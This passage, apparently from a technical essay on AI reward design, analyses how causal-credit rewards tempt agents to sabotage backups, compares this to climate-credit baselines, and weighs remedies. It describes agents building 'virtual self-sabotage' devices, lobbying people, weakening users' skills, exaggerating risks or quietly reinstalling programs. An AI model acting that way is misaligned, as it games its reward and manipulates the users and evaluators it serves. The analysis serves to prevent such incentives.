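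The objection is strongest when the two variables always change together in the data. If some players had learned to use the mace without coming to overrate it, the system could estimate the effect of each change. Farquhar and colleagues relate the problem to their stability requirement and concede that stability seems hard to prove.

### Sabotage that affects only the comparison

An agent may be able to lower a calculated baseline without damaging anything real. Koen Holtman found an example in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a car-making agent with a button that changes its goal. A term in the agent's reward cancels its incentive to press or disable the button. When the button is pressed, this term adds the value the agent could have expected under its old goal and subtracts the value it can expect under the new one. The agent calculates the subtracted value for a hypothetical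 agent in the same position that has only the new goal.

The real agent and the imagined one act identically after the button press, but they contain different reward functions. The real agent can therefore gain by building a device that reads the reward function in the agent's controller and slows production if that function is the imagined agent's. The device slows production only in the imagined factory, which lowers the subtracted value and so increases the real agent's reward. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". In his simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied people to press the button sooner, because it valued early rewards more than late ones.

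This resembles conditional disabling, except that the condition can occur only in the imagined case. Holtman first considers shielding the controller so that no device could read the reward function. He notes that this might not deter an agent with a mistaken understanding of physics, because the agent only has to believe that the device would work. He prefers to change the calculation so that the imagined controller contains the same reward function as the real one, which leaves no difference for a device to detect.

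The equivalent precaution for a whole-behaviour baseline is to start the imagined case before the agent has done anything. This is difficult for an assistant that people already use. If the evaluator simulates tomorrow without the assistant but starts from today's files, the simulation still includes whatever the assistant left in them.

### Estimating a world without the agent

An evaluator usually has to estimate a whole-behaviour baseline from old records, a comparison group or a simulation. An error in this estimate doesn't change the agent's incentive to disable the backup, provided the agent can't influence the error, because disabling it still lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.08, whatever fixed number the evaluator subtracts. But the error can affect which tasks the agent chooses. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly records the baselines of two identical standard tasks as 0.7 and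 0.9. The agent then expects a reward of 0.28 from one and 0.08 from the other, although it would add 0.18 to either. If it can choose its work, it will favour tasks with underestimated baselines, and the client will tend to overpay.

A second difficulty is that people may stop maintaining backups once they have an agent. A firm might stop training staff to fix bugs, so that their chance of success without the assistant falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The success rate with the assistant then falls to 0.93, even if the assistant did nothing to encourage the firm to stop training. The firm would presumably have kept training its staff if it had never had the assistant, so the whole-behaviour baseline is still 0.8 and the assistant earns 0.13. But if the assistant disappeared tomorrow, the success rate would fall by 0.63.

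Both numbers are correct. The first measures how much the firm has gained by having the assistant at all, and the second measures how much the firm now depends on it. Rewarding the assistant for the second number would give it a reason to encourage the decline in skills. Rewarding it for the first lowers its reward by 0.05 because of a decision other people made, which gives it some reason to remind the firm to keep its staff in practice. That could be useful, but the assistant might also oppose a sensible decision to cut training, because its reward doesn't include the money saved.

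As time passes, it becomes harder to say what the firm would have done without the assistant. The firm might have hired another programmer or bought a rival assistant. If the rival would have been just as good, the baseline is 0.98 and the first assistant has added nothing. A comparison group without the assistant would provide better evidence, but its users would miss out on the help. And the comparison would be unreliable if the assistant could affect that group, for instance by changing files that both groups use.

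### Climate policy as a backup

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, faced a similar problem with governments. It awards credits to projects that reduce greenhouse gas emissions in developing countries, and richer countries can use those credits to meet their own targets. The number of credits depends on how far emissions fall below a baseline. The reductions must also be *additional*, meaning they would not have happened without the mechanism. A law that would have required the same reductions is therefore a backup cause.

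Suppose a landfill emits the equivalent of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and a project could cut this to 20,000. The project would earn 80,000 credits a year. If the government passes a law requiring every landfill to make the same cut, and the baseline includes the law, the project earns no credits. At $10 a credit, the country loses $800,000 a year in revenue by passing the law. The government can protect this income without sabotaging anything, simply by not passing the law that would serve as the backup.

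The mechanism's governing board recognised the danger. The CDM Executive Board's *Clarifications on the Consideration of National and/or Sectoral Policies and Circumstances* record its agreement that baselines should take national policies into account "without creating perverse incentives" that might affect countries' contributions to the aims of the climate convention. The board's rules distinguish two kinds of policy:

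- *E+ policies* favour technologies or fuels with higher emissions. They count towards the baseline only if they were in place before the adoption of the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, as UNFCCC's *The Application of E+/E- Policies in the Assessment of Additionality*, a working paper for the board, explains. Otherwise, a government could subsidise coal and earn extra credits from the higher baseline.
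- *E− policies* favour technologies with lower emissions. The baseline can leave out those introduced since 11 November 2001, when countries adopted the mechanism's detailed rules. An earlier UNFCCC draft listed both this date and the 1997 date as possible cut-offs.

In the landfill example, the E− rule would keep the baseline at 100,000 tonnes even if the government passed the law. The project would still earn 80,000 credits, so the government would lose nothing by passing it. The rule leaves the government's later policies out of the baseline, much as a baseline can leave out all of the agent's behaviour.

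A fixed baseline may not be enough if a project must also pass a separate additionality test. If that test takes the law into account, the project could fail it and earn no credits, whatever its baseline. The working paper and a later draft, UNFCCC's *Guidelines on the Treatment of National and Sectoral Policies*, both discuss how to treat such policies when assessing additionality.

The E− rule can award credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. If the government would have passed the law without the rule, the project's 80,000 credits let their buyers emit 80,000 more tonnes with no additional reduction to compensate. The date of a law doesn't show whether the government passed it because it would keep the credits or would have passed it regardless. The evaluator of an AI agent faces the same choice whenever it can't tell which changes to the backup the agent caused. If it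 ignores them all, it will sometimes reward the agent for results that would have happened anyway.

Some critics of the mechanism claimed that it encouraged governments to delay climate policies, but direct evidence that governments did so for this reason is hard to find. There is better evidence about factories. CDC Climat Research's *10 lessons from 10 years of CDM* cites strong evidence that projects to destroy HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making refrigerants, gave plants perverse incentives. A plant that earns credits for each tonne it destroys can profit by producing more of the gas. But this is only weak evidence about how governments responded, because a plant can change its own production directly and quickly, whereas a government that delays a law has to weigh much more than the revenue from credits.

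## Putting the outcome first and protecting the backup

A baseline that leaves out the agent's behaviour has to be estimated, because nobody observes the world it describes. A designer who can't estimate it reliably can keep the ordinary but-for test and either change how much the credit counts or protect the backup directly. The calculations below are original unless a source is named, and they again use p = 0.9 and q = 0.8.

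### Paying for the outcome

The simplest fix is to reward the outcome instead of causation. Disabling the backup outright then loses the agent 0.08, and conditional disabling, which makes the backup fail only if the agent does not act, gains the agent nothing.

The drawback is that this rewards results that would have happened anyway. That matters less when training a program than when the reward is money, because the reward in training is just a number used to adjust the program.

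The designer may also lose some control over which tasks the agent chooses. Suppose the agent can choose between the standard task and the harder one described earlier, where its attempt works with probability 0.5 and the backup with probability 0.1. If the designer rewards only the outcome of the task the agent takes on, the expected reward is 0.98 for the standard task and 0.55 for the harder one, so the agent picks the standard task, where it is less useful. Rewarding the outcomes of both tasks reverses this choice, because the expected total is 1.08 if the agent takes the standard task and 1.35 if it takes the harder one. But the reward then also varies with luck on the task the agent didn't take on.

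### Mixing the two rewards

A designer might hope to keep some of the benefits of each by paying for the outcome and adding L times the but-for credit. If the agent disables the backup outright, its credit term rises by Lpq. It loses (1 − p)q of outcome reward, because sometimes only the backup would have worked, and it also gives up s, whatever the sabotage costs it. Disabling therefore pays when Lpq > (1 − p)q + s, or

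L > (1 − p)/p + s/(pq).

If disabling the backup carries no penalty of its own, the threshold in the standard example is 0.11. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the agent's reliability, and adds the threshold for conditional disabling. Conditional disabling doesn't reduce the outcome reward and raises the credit by q, so the agent gains from it whenever L > s/q.

| Agent's chance of success (p) | Outright disabling, free | Outright disabling, s = 0.05 | Conditional disabling, s = 0.05 |
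|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The same mixture becomes less safe as the agent improves. With L = 0.05 and no penalty for disabling the backup, an agent with p = 0.9 does better to leave it alone, but one with p above about 0.95 does better to disable it outright. A developer could therefore test a mixture, upgrade the model and create an incentive for sabotage without changing the reward. If conditional disabling also carries no penalty, every positive L is unsafe even before the upgrade.

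An L small enough to protect the backup may be too small to do anything useful. When the agent chooses between the two tasks and is rewarded only for the one it takes on, the standard task is worth 0.98 + 0.18L and the harder one 0.55 + 0.45L. The agent prefers the harder task only if L is above about 1.6, which is more than fourteen times the threshold for disabling the backup outright when doing so is free.

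### Ranking the outcome above causation

A designer could rank the outcome strictly first and use credit only to choose between plans that serve the outcome equally well. Philosophers have debated a similar ordering for deciding who is responsible for a bad outcome.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) hold people responsible for an outcome if their action was a causal factor in it and they had a reasonable alternative with a higher *avoidance potential*. An action is a causal factor if it is a necessary part of some set of actions that is enough to produce the outcome. An action's avoidance potential is the number of situations in which it would not be a causal factor, counting only situations that the other people involved could be expected to create.

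In Braham and van Hees's example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. They hold the first sniper responsible because he could have avoided being a causal factor, even though he could not have saved the victim. Because they require the alternative to be reasonable, they excuse people under threat, such as a driver who gives up a car to an armed carjacker who then uses it in a bank robbery.

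*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) argues that this approach gives the wrong priority to avoiding causation. In its counterexample, two assassins each control one switch on a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another works if only the second switch is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that the first switch will be on.

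| Second assassin's choice | Chance of explosion | Chance that the choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the second switch on | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Leave the second switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaving the switch off can count as a cause because one of the detonators needs it to be off. An assassin who wanted only to minimise the chance of causing the explosion would therefore turn the switch on and make the explosion certain. Beckers concludes that lowering the chance of the harm has to come first.

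Beckers still gives causation a role. If each member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, none of them can change the chance that the prisoner dies. A rule based only on that chance would hold nobody responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Under his definition, an agent that causes an outcome is responsible if, by its own estimates, another action would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely while making the agent less likely to cause it.

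Beckers leaves praise to future work, but the ordering is easy to reverse for good outcomes. The agent first looks for the plans with the highest chance of success, and then picks whichever of these gives it the most credit. In the standard example, an agent that uses but-for credit would compare these plans:

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected but-for credit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the backup alone | 0.98 | 0.18 |
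| Disable it outright | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Disable it conditionally | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Outright disabling now ranks last, however much credit it brings. Conditional disabling ranks first because it matches the highest chance of success and earns far more credit than leaving the backup alone. The ordering therefore removes the incentive for outright disabling but not for conditional disabling.

Putting the outcome first also fails to protect the backup from a perfectly reliable agent. When p = 1, success is certain with or without the backup, so the agent can disable it outright and raise its expected credit from 0.2 to 1. An agent that wrongly believes it is perfect has the same incentive. If its real chance of success is 0.9, disabling the backup reduces the success rate from 0.98 to 0.90.

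A nearly perfect agent may have trouble detecting that disabling the backup lowers the success rate. With p = 0.999, the drop is 0.0008. An agent that learned only from successes and failures would need about 7,500 trials of each plan before this difference was twice its standard error. Until then, it might reasonably treat the plans as tied.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the chance of the outcome to α times any increase in the chance of causing it. He measures both increases against a baseline, the action least likely to lead to the outcome, and breaks ties by choosing the action least likely to cause it. An agent that minimises this score for a harm still puts avoiding the harm first, because the baseline action scores zero and no other action can score less. But an agent that maximises the score for a good outcome trades the chance of the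 outcome against the chance of causing it, with α playing the role of L, so a designer who wants the strict ordering can't get it by rewarding this score.

A more basic problem with ranking credit second is that credit then affects the agent's choice only between plans with the same chance of success, so it can't improve that chance. The condition of the backup would be a better tiebreaker. Conditional disabling would then rank below leaving the backup alone, and so would outright disabling by a perfect agent.

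### Penalizing damage to the backup

A designer who wants to keep the but-for reward can also penalize the agent for damaging the backup. Suppose the evaluator measures how often the backup would succeed if the agent made no attempt, and subtracts c times any fall in that rate from the agent's reward. Either kind of disabling lowers the rate from q to 0, so the penalty is cq. Outright disabling earns pq more credit, and conditional disabling earns q more. Setting c above 1 therefore deters both, and the designer doesn't need to know p or q.

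The designer needs to decide whose damage counts. Suppose the backup is an old program that the user no longer wants to maintain. Retiring it raises the agent's expected credit by 0.72. But if the designer has set c = 2 and penalizes the agent for every fall in the backup's success rate, the agent also loses 1.6, for a net loss of 0.88. The agent can avoid that loss by stopping the user, perhaps by exaggerating the risks or quietly reinstalling the program. With c = 1, it would gain only 0.08 by interfering, so a larger safety margin against sabotage gives the agent a stronger reason to interfere with the user.

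The AI researcher Alex Turner calls this kind of behaviour *clinginess*. His post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* discusses penalties meant to stop an agent from causing side effects. Suppose an agent pushes a vase aside and a person then decides to break it, which they could not have done where the vase was before. If the penalty is based on a comparison with a world where the agent did nothing, the breakage counts against the agent. An agent penalised for other people's choices in this way has a reason to restrict those choices.

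Turner's solution is to compare, at each step, what happens if the agent acts with what happens if it stops. This penalizes the agent only for effects that actually occur and that depend on its acting at that step. He argues that this avoids penalizing the agent for what other people do, but concedes that the agent can then escape the penalty by getting somebody else to do the damage.

The backup has the same problem. If the designer exempts anything the user does, the agent gains the full 0.72 by persuading the user to retire the program. It could truthfully point out that the program is old and that the agent has handled every recent task. Turner asks how to distinguish manipulation from normal behaviour without value judgements, and becomes more pessimistic about finding a concise answer.

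A commenter doubts that the trade-off is so stark. The commenter argues that preventing people from acting is also a large effect, so a penalty that covers people's reactions might encourage the agent to avoid undue influence instead of controlling people. In the example, the penalty would apply to blocking the retirement as well as to causing it. Turner replies that he doesn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive to offset it.

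The same commenter raises a problem with delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it, a step-by-step comparison made when the vase breaks starts with the vase already on the belt in both cases. Turner answers that each comparison should run indefinitely into the future, so that the breakage counts against the step that put the vase there. An evaluator would need to look equally far ahead to catch an assistant that set a user's password to expire next month.

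In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Turner describes a later measure that penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. In one experiment, an agent could shove a box into a corner or take a slightly longer path around it. The penalty encourages the agent to go around, because it could not get the box out of the corner again.

This might deter an assistant from permanently deleting the user's log file. It would probably do less to stop an assistant from locking the user out with a password it keeps. The assistant could restore access at any time, so its own abilities would hardly change even though the user's did.

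### Rewarding what the user can do alone

When the backup is a person's skill, the designer can reward the assistant for preserving or improving it. In the two-session example, the user's later chance of succeeding alone is 0.3 if the assistant does the work and 0.8 if it teaches. Suppose the designer adds W times this chance to the assistant's reward.

| Main reward | Total if the assistant does the work | Total if it teaches | Teaching pays if |
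|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted success | 1.8 + 0.3W | 1.8 + 0.8W | W > 0 |
| Uplift | 1.0 + 0.3W | 0.5 + 0.8W | W > 1 |

A bonus for unaided success works much better alongside a reward for assisted success than alongside uplift. With the assisted-success reward, any positive weight W on the bonus is enough to favor teaching, provided teaching doesn't lower assisted success. If teaching lowered it in the first session from 0.9 to 0.85, W would have to exceed only 0.1. With uplift, the bonus must outweigh the incentive to weaken the user. If the assistant collected uplift in N later sessions instead of one, and the user's skill stayed at 0.3 without teaching or 0.8 with it, W would have to exceed N.

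To measure unaided success, the evaluator has to let the user work alone. If a user has a 0.5 chance of succeeding alone and a 0.9 chance with help, each test reduces the expected number of successes by 0.4. The evaluator would probably test only a small random sample of sessions and keep the assistant from influencing which ones are chosen.

The test should also measure what the user has learned, not what they can reuse from the assistant's earlier work. Like the test Macina and colleagues used for their tutor, a test for the programming assistant would give the user a new script with the same kind of fault and no access to earlier conversations.

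Their results suggest that such a reward can produce useful habits without specifying them. The largest tutor more than doubled how often it asked the student to justify an answer. But unlike their simulated student, a real user can lose skill when the assistant does the work, so the experiment does not show how strongly that loss would discourage an assistant from handing over solutions.

A large bonus could make the assistant worse for people who don't want a lesson. With W = 1 and a reward for assisted success, the assistant would give up as much as 0.5 of a success in the first session to teach instead of doing the work. Somebody whose script must run before a meeting would rightly object. The bonus would also give the assistant a reason to encourage users to keep skills they no longer need. Users could choose which skills to keep, but the assistant might then try to influence their choice.

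### Testing whether the damage was deliberate

An evaluator who knew why an agent had weakened its backup could avoid some of these problems by penalizing only deliberate damage. Under the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the test is whether the agent would still act the same way if the effect were guaranteed.

The evaluator can apply this test without knowing the agent's goals, by bringing about the effect in advance and checking whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an assistant often deletes the user's log file. The evaluator runs the assistant in two copies of the environment, one where the user can fix the bug and one where the user is already visibly locked out. If the assistant deletes the file to disable the user, it has no reason to do so in the second copy, but if it deletes the file while installing an update, it should do so in both.

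Because the test concerns a particular outcome, such as the user's failure, it can show whether the agent is trying to weaken the backup or protect it, which a causal diagram does not determine. The test also works for conditional disabling. If the backup is already broken, a device that would break it adds nothing to the agent's credit, so an agent that installs the device for credit should stop if installing it takes any effort.

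Some actions have more than one purpose. Suppose an assistant deletes the log file both to disable the user and to free disk space, and either reason would be enough. If the evaluator only locks the user out, the assistant will still delete the file for the space, and the sabotage will look unintended. The formal definition therefore uses the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed together, would make some other action just as good. In this example, the evaluator would have to both lock the user out and provide the disk space.

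Persuasion requires a different comparison, because an assistant that recommends retiring an insecure program intends the user to retire it whether the assistant is being honest or wants more credit. The evaluator could distinguish the two cases by guaranteeing the assistant full credit whatever happens to the program. An honest assistant should still recommend retiring it, while one that wanted more credit would no longer have a reason to.

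The paper demonstrates the test on a video-game agent and on GPT-4. The game agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course. GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

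These demonstrations also suggest how the test could miss sabotage. The paper proves that the behavioural test agrees with its definition of intention if the agent always adapts optimally and departs from the alternative only for a strictly higher reward. Trained systems may not meet these conditions. An assistant that learned to delete log files under a but-for reward might keep deleting them out of habit, even when the user is already locked out, and so appear innocent. It might also keep deleting them if doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

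The test can also falsely indicate intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The paper suggests that the extra sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Similarly, an assistant that sees a locked account might become more careful with every file. The evaluator could check for this by locking an unrelated account in another set of runs.

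Penalizing only deliberate damage would be unsafe even with a perfect test of intention, because training could still reinforce accidents that disable the backup.
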